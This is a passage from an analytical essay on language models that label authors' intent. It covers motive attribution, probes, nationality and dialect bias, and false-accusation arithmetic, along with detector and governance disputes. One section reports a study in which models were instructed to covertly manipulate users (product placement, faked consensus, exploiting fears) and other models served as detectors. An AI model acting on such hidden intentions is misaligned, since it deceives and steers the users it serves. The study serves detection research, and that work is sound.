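| Kept quiet | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Reported it inside the company | 11.8 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Told the regulator | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3 | 1 | 7 | 93 |

The human answers are a comparison, not the truth about the motive. Stephan and Dr Bauer are invented, so nothing can settle whether people were too suspicious or the model too trusting. The formats also differed, since people answered an open question in German, while Gemma finished an English sentence and the researchers kept only the first sentence of its reply, which left Gemma less room to give a second motive.

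The last column matters more for intent labelling. Adding one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised the share of answers naming a harmful motive from almost nothing to between 55% and 93%. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair had little effect, so the grudge made the difference. But having a grudge doesn't show that Stephan acted on it, because someone can dislike a colleague and still report them out of duty. Nobody tested the grudge version on people, who might have drawn the same conclusion. An operator should still expect that whoever supplies the background, such as a user who reports a post and adds a comment about its author, can largely determine the verdict.

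The model was not charitable to everyone either. When Stephan kept quiet, all 100 of its answers gave self-interest as his motive, compared with 81% of the human answers.

Wu and Shi also investigated why the model reports so little malice. Its internal state might contain little sign of malice, or it might contain a sign that the model has been trained to leave out of its answers. To find out, they trained linear probes on short texts about 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then used the probes to read the model's internal state just before it gave its rating. They put the probe reading and the rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one.

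When Dr Bauer reported to the compliance office, the internal reading and the rating roughly agreed on the wish to harm, at 0.10 and −0.02, a difference within the margin of error. The ratings for good motives were higher than the internal readings, at 1.18 against 0.69 for duty and 0.79 against 0.05 for concern for others. Malice was therefore missing from both the internal state and the answer, while much of the evidence of good motives appeared only in the answer. The probe could detect malice, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt.

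This affects how an operator could correct the bias. Adjusting the model's answers to match human ratings might lower its inflated ratings of good motives, but it can't recover signs of bad motives that the model never represented internally. Wu and Shi instead shifted the model's internal state towards the wish to harm. This brought the ratings of both bad motives close to the human level, but also raised the rating of concern for others, which was already too high.

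The internal evidence comes from one 12-billion-parameter model. A probe of this kind finds only one type of pattern, so the model might represent malice in some other way. Wu received support from Anthropic, which makes four of the models tested, though the company had no part in the design or analysis.

An operator who compared only a model's overall moral verdicts with people's could easily overlook such a default. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave the Dr Bauer story to five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the four versions much as people did. But people rated Dr Bauer's concern for others the same whether or not Dr Bauer reported the fraud, while every model rated it higher when Dr Bauer did, by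 0.65 to 3.52 points.

The charitable default doesn't hold for every task or model. Gemma 3 flagged almost every chart in *True (VIS) Lies*. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of models as annotators, found that Mistral classified 75.2% of a set of tweets as hate speech, while the reference labels put the share at 43.0%. On tweets about abortion, the models erred towards milder labels. The reference labels counted 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but the three models tested labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way.

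### The same words under different names

An author's nationality can change a model's response, just as a grudge can, even though nationality is usually irrelevant to why someone accuses a colleague and a grudge is not.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, and briefly explained its rating. It rated every statement under ten different prompts, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models. One prompt named no author. The other nine attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or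 to one of the four models by name.

When no author was named, the four models agreed with nearly every statement, and their average ratings were above 90 out of 100. All four gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". Across all topics, the ratings of DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, fell most, by about 6 points. On politics and international relations, ratings fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (which could be chance) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

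In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese individual would be expected to support the One-China principle. The score for a statement defending a free press fell from 0.95 to 0.20 for a similar reason.

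The effect was not always directed against China. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 0.95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA". DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements on the war in Gaza under a Chinese name tag and slightly less with those under an American one. The researchers saw no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics.

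Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. If so, the models penalise dissenters most, because a Chinese author who repeats the official line fits the assumption.

The experiment is indirect evidence about intent labels, because it measured models' agreement with statements and never asked them why the author had written one. A model can disagree with someone it labels sincere. The experiment does show that a claimed nationality can change how a model judges identical words, and a system that finds an opinion implausible for its author might then label it insincere. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

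A newer experiment on a different task found much smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing quality of four texts out of 10. Popov had written all four and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked each version 152 times. On average, the "Chen" versions scored at most 0.05 points lower than the "Sergey" versions.

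Some differences on single texts were larger than the averages. Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for a sample exam answer and 0.35 points less for an extract from a book. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave "Chen" 0.22 points more for the exam answer and 0.28 points less for an article about chess. These differences are small on a ten-point scale and concern quality, not motive. But an author is judged on one text, and an opposite bias on someone else's text doesn't make up for a bias against theirs, so a source-swap test should report the differences on individual texts as well as the average.

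Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for such a test. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes models that compared texts labelled by source. The models favoured texts attributed to experts most, followed by those attributed to other humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels. DeepSeek Reasoner's remark about the One-China principle was unusually revealing by comparison.

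*Talent or Luck?* (2025) comes closer to motive by examining whether models attribute someone's success or failure to personal qualities or to circumstances. In scenarios that paired two people of different nationalities, models tended to attribute success to circumstances and failure to the person when the pair included someone African, Greek or German. The study was not about authors, but an intent labeller makes a similar choice when it attributes a false sentence to bad luck or bad faith.

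### Dialect and the people who write the labels

Writing can reveal its author's group even when the author's name is removed. The best evidence concerns African American English, and most of it predates current language models. It is about judgments of offensiveness rather than intent, though annotators and models may well use the same cues for both.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that models trained on common hate-speech collections labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the problem lay with the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found bias in the same direction in all five. *Demoting Racial Bias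 in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false-positive rate as high as 46% for African American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review this history in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

Some of the old models remain available. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran the toxicity model ToxicBERT on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English, after removing usernames and links. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tweets, another model had assigned the dialects, and Ghimire assumed that none of the tweets was toxic.

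A matched pair of sentences is cleaner evidence, though it is only one example. ToxicBERT scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" at 0.90. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.70 would flag only the second sentence, even though the rule doesn't mention religion.

Newer and more capable systems do not necessarily treat groups more evenly. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, distinguished harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served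 and worst-served languages grew.

Annotators' own beliefs can affect how they label training examples. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than those of other annotators. The small models trained on MALINT did well largely by learning their annotators' habits, and a model would learn a habit of hearing hostility in a dialect in the same way.

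One remedy is to recruit annotators from the group that a text concerns, since outsiders can miss harm as well as exaggerate it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts that contained a slur against their own group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was small and drawn from networks of AI researchers, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They suggest that even insiders have to guess when there are no clear cues to who the author is and what they intend. For two of the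 three slurs, Perspective's scores fitted the annotators' judgments better when the annotators assumed that the author was an outsider. Perspective would therefore tend to score someone using a reclaimed slur about themselves as if an outsider had used it as an insult.

### How unequal errors become a false fact about a group

Such differences can grow if a system learns from its own verdicts. Suppose an operator screens 1,000 texts from each of two groups, and 20 texts in each group are meant to deceive. The detector catches 80% of the deceptive texts in each group. It wrongly flags 2% of the honest texts from Group A and 4% of those from Group B, perhaps because Group B writes in a dialect that was rare in the training data.

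| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Texts written to deceive | 20 | 20 |
| Deceptive texts flagged (80%) | 16 | 16 |
| Honest texts flagged | 2% of 980 = 19.6 | 4% of 980 = 39.2 |
| All texts flagged | 35.6 | 55.2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45% | 29% |

Groups A and B deceive equally often, but the detector flags about 36 texts from Group A and 55 from Group B. The whole difference comes from the detector wrongly flagging more honest authors in Group B. An operator who counts every flag as a deception will conclude that Group B deceives about one and a half times as often as Group A (55.2 ÷ 35.6 = 1.55).

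If the operator then trains the system on those flags, the error carries into the next round. Suppose the system weighs the evidence in each text against the apparent rate of deception in the author's group. The apparent odds of deception are now 35.6 to 964.4 (0.037) for Group A and 55.2 to 944.8 (0.058) for Group B. A text from Group B would need evidence only about 63% as strong (0.037 ÷ 0.058) to receive the same verdict. The system will flag more honest texts from Group B, and the new flags will seem to confirm the old ones. Deleting the group's name from the data may not prevent this, because dialect can indicate the group.

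Extra scrutiny has a similar effect without any retraining. If the operator reacts to the first results by screening 2,000 texts from Group B and 1,000 from Group A, it will collect about 110 flags from Group B and 36 from Group A. The totals will show about three times as many suspected deceivers in Group B, although no author's behaviour has changed.

Human review breaks the loop only if reviewers can tell which flags are wrong. Perfect reviewers would confirm 16 deceptive texts in each group, and the difference between the groups would disappear. If reviewers instead confirmed all the correct flags and half the false ones, the operator would count 25.8 deceptions in Group A and 35.6 in Group B, and Group B would still appear to deceive 1.4 times as often. Reviews of intent are likely to be imperfect because reviewers often have no more evidence of the author's purpose than the software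 used, and they may share the assumptions built into it.

The system's flags can also end up in the data that the operator uses to test it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of software that recommends products or content, distinguishes between output that distorts a system's training data and output that distorts its test set. If the operator in the example treated the flags as right answers, the detector would get a perfect score for both groups. The 39 honest authors in Group B would count as successes, and the four deceptive texts that the detector missed in each group would count as honest.

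Feedback does not always entrench a bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations of a system that recommends content to two groups of users. In one, feedback brought in accurate new information about what people liked, and an initial error about one group disappeared over 50,000 steps. In another, the training data soon became representative of one group but took much longer to become representative of the other. Intent labelling usually lacks the accurate feedback that corrected the error in the first simulation. A recommender can observe what people choose, but an operator rarely finds out what an author meant, unless the author admits to deceiving people or an investigator finds that the author was paid.

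## How many people would be wrongly accused

That example used invented error rates. Wu and colleagues measured error rates on DeceptionDecoded, their collection of news items that GPT-4o wrote to their instructions. When asked what each item implied, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 71.0% of the subtly misleading captions and 92.9% of the significantly misleading ones, an average of 82%. It also flagged 6.5% of the faithful captions as misleading.

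Suppose a platform runs a detector with those rates over a million posts, 10,000 (1%) of them written to mislead. The detector flags 8,195 of the misleading posts and 64,350 (6.5%) of the other 990,000. Precision is 8,195 ÷ 72,545, or about 11%. For every deceptive post it catches, the platform wrongly accuses someone nearly eight times.

The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

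| Share of posts meant to mislead | Right flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds | 546,333 | 21,667 | 96% |
| 10% | 81,950 | 58,500 | 58% |
| 1% | 8,195 | 64,350 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 820 | 64,935 | 1.2% |

The top row has the same mix as the benchmark, where two captions in three are misleading. The detector's error rates are the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is deceptive by 0.8195 ÷ 0.065, or about 12.6. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 8.

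At a base rate of 1%, the detector rightly flags 8,195 posts. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only that many of the 990,000 honest posts, a false-positive rate of 0.83%, or about an eighth of the measured rate. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one honest post in a thousand.

An author's risk of being wrongly accused also grows with every post. At a false-positive rate of 6.5%, an honest author who posts 20 times has a 74% chance of receiving at least one bad-intent label. At 0.83%, the chance is still 15%. These figures assume that errors are independent. A detector probably misreads some people's style repeatedly, so the wrong labels would fall on fewer authors, some of whom would receive many.

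### Why the measured rates may not hold

The detector in the benchmark had a trustworthy article on each event, which a platform often can't provide. Without the article, GPT-4o missed most of the subtle distortions. Wu and colleagues reported that comparison only for misleading captions, so it doesn't show how many honest captions GPT-4o would have flagged without the article.

The 6.5% also comes entirely from faithful paraphrases, since the collection contains no honest mistakes. If 20,000 of the million posts were mistakes like the parent's, and the detector flagged them as often as it flags deliberate distortions, it would wrongly flag another 16,390 posts. Even if it never flagged an accurate post, only a third of its flags would then be right.

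The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model wrongly flags faithful items. When the researchers added a hint that the news might contain intentional distortions, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 27% of the faithful items, up from 14%. These figures pool captions and pictures, and come from a prompt about consistency. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from flagging 4% to 97%, although the prompt told it to rely on the evidence.

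Some differences between the test and real use favour the detector. The misleading captions had the tone of professional news. Models caught more of them when the researchers rewrote them in the openly sensational style of much real disinformation. Newer models may also make fewer errors of both kinds.

### Stricter thresholds and second checks

A more cautious detector wrongly flags fewer posts but also catches fewer deceptive ones, as the other models in the benchmark show. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini flagged only 0.7% of the faithful captions and caught only 16% of the misleading ones. At a base rate of 1%, that gives 1,630 correct flags and 6,930 wrong ones in a million posts, a precision of 19%. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 0.1% and caught 11%, which raises precision to 53% but misses 8,895 of the 10,000 deceptive posts. The 53% is uncertain because the benchmark has only 2,000 faithful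 captions, so 0.1% is about two of them, and one more wrong flag would have cut precision to 43%.

In theory, a second check does better. If another detector with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates examined the 72,545 flagged posts, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 6,716 correct flags and 4,183 wrong ones would remain. Precision would rise from 11% to 62%, but the second detector would miss about 1,500 deceptive posts that the first had caught. However, two models often share the same tendencies, as the chart study by Blasilli and Angelini found. If the second detector confirmed every correct flag and half of the wrong ones, precision would reach only 20%.

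People could do the second check instead. At one minute per post, one person would need about 150 eight-hour days to check 72,545 flags, and a minute is little time to work out what somebody meant.

People who review a model's verdicts may not improve them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half of the accounts contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI model, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants relied more on the accurate model. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when it was an accusation of lying, and their corrections made the results worse or no better. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their ability to spot lies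 and perhaps to the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

That reluctance hurt accuracy because half of the accounts were deceptive. If one post in a hundred were deceptive, the same reluctance would mostly spare honest authors. The participants were members of the public, and trained moderators who see thousands of flags might behave differently.

### When the hidden intention belongs to a language model

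The same calculation appears in research on text written by language models. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied "hidden intentions", their term for covert aims in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories include slipping product placement into neutral advice, faking a consensus and exploiting a user's fears. They instructed two small models to behave in these ways on certain topics and normally on others. Half of the resulting 4,000 replies were manipulative, and the right answers were known in advance, much as they are when people are assigned an intent. Three annotators checked a tenth of the replies.

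Other language models then judged the replies. Judges that knew which kind of manipulation to look for did fairly well; GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of the clean replies and missed 12% of the manipulative ones. The table shows the harder and more realistic setting, in which the judge had to say whether a reply was manipulative without knowing which kind to look for. The last two columns apply the calculation above to the average error rates.

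| Judge | Clean replies flagged | Manipulative replies missed | Precision if half are manipulative | Precision if 1% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 60% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 88% | 7% |
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 94% | 14% |

GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest of the four models. It raised half as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 but missed more of the manipulation. When the researchers gave it the definitions of all ten categories, it missed less of the manipulation (18%) but flagged 21% of the clean replies, twice as many as before. Listing many possible bad intents in a labelling scheme may therefore lead to more wrong accusations.

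Some of these false alarms may be correct, because the researchers assumed one intention per reply and counted it as an error when a judge noticed a different one. But the test was also easy, because the manipulation was overt, confined to a single reply, and produced by small models following instructions. Srivastav and colleagues expect detection to be harder in real use, and conclude that rules against manipulative AI, such as those in the EU's AI Act, rely on a detector that doesn't yet exist. Better models could change that, but for half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, GPT-5.4 would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.7% without missing more manipulation.

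### What readers do with a verdict

A wrong flag does more damage when readers believe it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* using lies, which are close to what an intent label such as "meant to mislead" describes.

Researchers asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and paid a bonus for a convincing lie. They trained a small language model on the statements. It correctly labelled 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements, so it labelled almost two thirds of all statements as lies. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, knowing that half were false. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and the writer was guaranteed a bonus only if the judge did not accuse them.

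| What the judge was offered | Judges who accused the writer | Accusations that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 19% | 41% |
| The algorithm's verdict, shown to everyone | 30% | 61% |
| The algorithm's verdict, for 5p | 32% | 51% |

Without the algorithm, people accused far fewer writers than the number they knew to be lying. The algorithm increased accusations by more than half, and when people had to pay to see its prediction, their accusations were no more accurate than chance.

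About a third of the judges offered the verdict bought it. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the judges who saw that verdict without asking for it. The buyers were probably not just more suspicious people. In another group, judges who asked for a verdict but never received one accused the writer only slightly more often than those who hadn't asked, and that difference could be chance.

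This fits with Loconte and colleagues' finding that people resist a machine's accusation when they didn't ask for it, but many who ask for a verdict follow it. A warning on every suspicious post may therefore change fewer minds than a button that lets doubtful readers check an author.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which studies how disclosing an AI lie detector's quality affects people, points out that nobody told the judges the algorithm's overall accuracy of 67%, so they had to guess how good it was. Half the statements in the experiment were lies. If only one in a hundred were, fewer than 2% of the algorithm's accusations would be right, so the 67% figure would have misled the judges outside the experiment. The statements were about harmless weekend plans and only pennies were at stake, so the experiment can't show how often people would accuse a neighbour or a journalist.

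### Substack's scan button

Substack, a newsletter platform, introduced a button of this kind on 21 July 2026, though for a different question. Its chief executive, Best (2026), explained in *Against Claudefishing* that readers can scan new posts and comments of more than 100 words for an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. Pangram supplies the detector, and only readers who ask see the result. Three weeks later, *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026) reported that the feature had polarised users. Some writers feared that a single false result would ruin their reputation, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*.

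At the reported error rates, detecting AI writing would produce far fewer wrong accusations than labelling intent. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* quotes a University of Chicago study that found "essentially zero" errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages. AI writing is also common. Pangram's scan flagged 21.9% of Substack posts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to the newsletter techtrenches.dev. If 200,000 posts in a million involved AI, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean wrongly flagging 80 of the 800,000 human posts, compared with 64,350 in the intent example.

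Pangram is least reliable on short texts. It classifies segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and adds up the results to get the percentage readers see, so "54%" doesn't mean that AI wrote half the text. techtrenches.dev describes a test by the writer Freddie deBoer, in which Pangram classed a 300-word passage from one of deBoer's old posts as 100% AI and the 5,000-word essay containing it as 100% human. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) reports that Pangram labelled two transcripts of people speaking in meetings as entirely AI-generated, though both were shorter than Substack's 100-word minimum.

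Anyone can recognise these as errors, because whether a machine wrote a text depends on how it was produced, and a recording of a meeting or drafts of an essay may show that. Outsiders can also test the detector on texts that are older than the technology. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which counts against the claim that it mistakes careful African English for AI. The test doesn't prove the company's figure, since a detector with a true error rate of up to about 2% could also make no errors in 150 articles, but a larger sample could test that figure. Labels of intent can't be checked this way, because older texts may also have been written to mislead.

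Substack also gives writers remedies that suit a label about a checkable fact. They can scan a draft before publishing, describe how they work, switch off detection or remove a scan they believe is mistaken. If the label were about intent, these remedies would protect the operative as much as the parent. Even on Substack, nobody reviews a result before readers see it. If a writer switches detection off, readers see a notice that it is unavailable, which may look suspicious.

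Readers may also infer things from a correct label that it doesn't show. Best concedes that Pangram can't detect how much human care went into a text. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) raises the same worry about watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in AI-written text, which would mark a writer's work much the same whether the writer used AI only for editing or for everything. techtrenches.dev cites an experiment in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 people. Readers who thought AI had written an application rated the applicant lower on competence and morality. Readers were also more likely to suspect international students of using AI. Participants saw no label, so the experiment doesn't show whether a percentage from Pangram would make such judgments harsher.

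## Who decides what the labels mean

The labelling scheme defines which accusations are correct, so the number of wrong accusations depends on it. An operator could reduce its false positives without changing the software by defining malice so broadly that the parent's post counts as malicious. Whoever writes the scheme therefore decides part of the outcome before a model processes any text.

### What MALINT's scheme settles in advance

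In MALINT, a collection of news articles that fact-checkers helped build, annotators could label intent only in articles they had already judged to be disinformation. Four invented authors, each writing about a vaccine trial run by a health ministry, illustrate the effect of this rule.

| Author | What the author wants | Is the article accurate? | Likely label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reporter who documents a real cover-up | To expose the ministry | Yes | None |
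| A reporter who misreads the documents | To expose the ministry | No | Undermining public institutions |
| An operative who times a true report to cause alarm | Fewer vaccinations | Yes | None |
| A press officer who denies that a halted trial has stopped | To protect the ministry | No | None clearly fits |

The labels depend on accuracy and storyline, not on the writer's aims. The two reporters have the same aim, but only the careless one gets a malicious label. The operative and the press officer both set out to manipulate readers, and neither has an obvious place in the scheme.

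The category of undermining public institutions is especially broad. Modzelewski and colleagues define it to include "undermining official communications, insinuating bad intentions or falsely exposing corruption". Only the last requires a false claim. Official statements are sometimes wrong, and a doctor who disputes one in good faith undermines it. If the doctor's article also contains a misleading claim, annotators can label the article with a goal that the definition links to weakening Western democracies and lowering the public's resistance to outside influence. They used this label more than any other, on 321 of the 584 disinformation articles (55%).

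The category for international organisations has a similar problem. One of its examples is presenting the European Union as an authoritarian body that imposes its will on others, a view many voters sincerely hold. The guidelines exempt opinions and unproven theories only if the author doesn't intend to mislead. Annotators therefore still have to judge the author's intention, which, according to the same guidelines, they can mostly only presume.

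The choice of articles shows the same tendency. The team collected them under eight themes, including "anti-Europeanism and anti-Atlanticism" and "institutional and media distrust". No theme covers false reassurance by governments, so a model trained on the collection has few examples from which to learn to recognise cases like the press officer's.

The rule that protects accurate reporters can also be lost when somebody else reuses the scheme. When the researchers tested whether large language models could name the intents, they gave the models the category names and asked about every test article, including credible ones. They did not instruct the models to check accuracy first. A true exposé does undermine the credibility of a public institution, so a model that takes that category name literally could call it malicious.

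### The designers' defence

Modzelewski and colleagues would answer that their use of the category should not worry critics, because they ask about an article's intent only after it has failed a fact-check. Fact-checkers with at least three years' experience in accredited organisations helped to write the guidelines. The categories and themes draw on earlier research and on reports by the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, one of which covered disinformation in 20 European countries. The team also had a practical reason for treating honest and deliberate falsehoods alike: a false story can help a campaign even if the person who spreads it believes it.

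The guidelines describe the intent step as potentially the most subjective part of the analysis, and the paper acknowledges that its fixed list of categories may contain bias. The team published the annotations from every stage, so critics can see where the annotators first disagreed rather than trust the final consensus. The paper also argues that the categories apply outside Europe, because intent-based prompting helped on other collections whose topics include the Rohingya refugee crisis and Venezuelan politics. This is evidence that the categories help detect disinformation elsewhere, but not that people there would accept them as fair descriptions of why someone writes.

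I think the defence works for research on storylines, where "undermining public institutions" is shorthand for a familiar kind of false story. It fails once an operator puts those words beside a named author, because readers will take them as a statement about that person.

### Four possible holders of control

Somebody has to own the definitions, and the candidates differ mainly in how outsiders can hold them to account.

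| Who writes the definitions | How outsiders can check them | What limits the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A platform | They can read its rules, appeal, and test any code and data it releases | The company chooses what to release and can change the rules |
| A private rater | They can read its criteria, compare its ratings and sue it, and customers can leave | The people it rates are usually not its customers |
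| A government | They can go to court, to the press or to elected representatives | Cases are slow, and the government has power over its critics in the meantime |
| Users, who each pick a labeller | They can switch to another labeller | The labelled author has no say in the choice |

Letting users choose who labels posts avoids imposing one definition on everyone. In 2024 the social network Bluesky began letting people subscribe to labelling services run by others and decide whether a given label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. This works well for labels that users can judge for themselves, such as "contains spiders", but less well for labels about motives. A subscriber can't easily tell when a service is wrong about a stranger, and may prefer one that confirms what they already think of the other side. User choice also does little to help an author whom a service with a million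 subscribers calls a liar.

The arrangements also interfere with one another. In the United States, the federal government has recently used its powers against a private rater and against people who study how platforms moderate.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites, and advertisers use the ratings to decide where to place ads. Its criteria include whether a site verifies its information, regularly corrects errors and discloses who owns and finances it, according to FIRE, the free-speech group that represents the company in court. NewsGuard does not rate motives. Sites across the political spectrum have objected to low scores.

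In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and later its chair, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of the company's ratings, methods and communications dating back to 2018. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. Meanwhile the FTC approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, claiming the agency was retaliating against it for its journalism.

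The FTC's case is about competition. It alleges that the largest advertising agencies colluded, and in April the FTC (2026) announced action against them with a coalition of states. The concern is real, because if a few agencies that place a large share of all advertising rely on the same list, a site with a low rating could lose much of its income without having broken any law. In its order refusing to withdraw the demand, the FTC denied retaliating and said NewsGuard would have to show, among other things, an action "sufficient to deter a person of ordinary firmness". Foretek (2026), in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, reported that the FTC also told the court NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

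NewsGuard's best evidence is the wording of the settlement. Three agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed not to direct advertisers' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. A ban on collusion would only stop the agencies from agreeing on a common list, but this settlement also restricts what each agency may consider when it acts alone. The FTC can answer that the settlement leaves the choice to advertisers, who may still ask for NewsGuard's ratings.

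The dispute is also about intent, because retaliation depends on why an agency acted. As in Counterman's case, the evidence is a series of statements over time, here by an official who later had power over the company. Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, brought a parallel case. An order in that case from the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025) quotes Ferguson promising to investigate advertiser boycotts and to stand up to "the radical left".

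After the settlement, the FTC withdrew its demand and closed the investigation (The Washington Times, 2026). The case continued because the restrictions on the agencies remain. A co-chief executive of NewsGuard told MediaPost that the company would keep challenging the Omnicom condition (*FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). Judge Dabney Friedrich denied a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and in early October 2026 the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

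NewsGuard's experience suggests that rating sources without judging motives may not keep a rater out of political trouble. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders check the rater, but officials can still decide that the criteria are a cover for something else.

### The visa policy on moderation researchers

The State Department targeted people who study labels. A policy announced in May 2025 required consular officers to scrutinise visa applicants for work on content moderation that the administration regarded as censorship. In December 2025 the government extended the policy to lawful permanent residents, who could face deportation for work related to disinformation. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics, journalists and civil-society groups, challenged the policy in court.

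The government argued that it needed to protect Americans' speech from coercion by foreign officials. Chief Judge James Boasberg accepted that it may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor speech in the United States. But the policy also covered researchers and fact-checkers, and only those who favoured more moderation. Boasberg found that it probably discriminated by viewpoint, and that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". This account comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the coalition challenging the policy, but Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* also reports that he thought the coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted protected viewpoints. In July 2026 he suspended the policy while the case proceeds.

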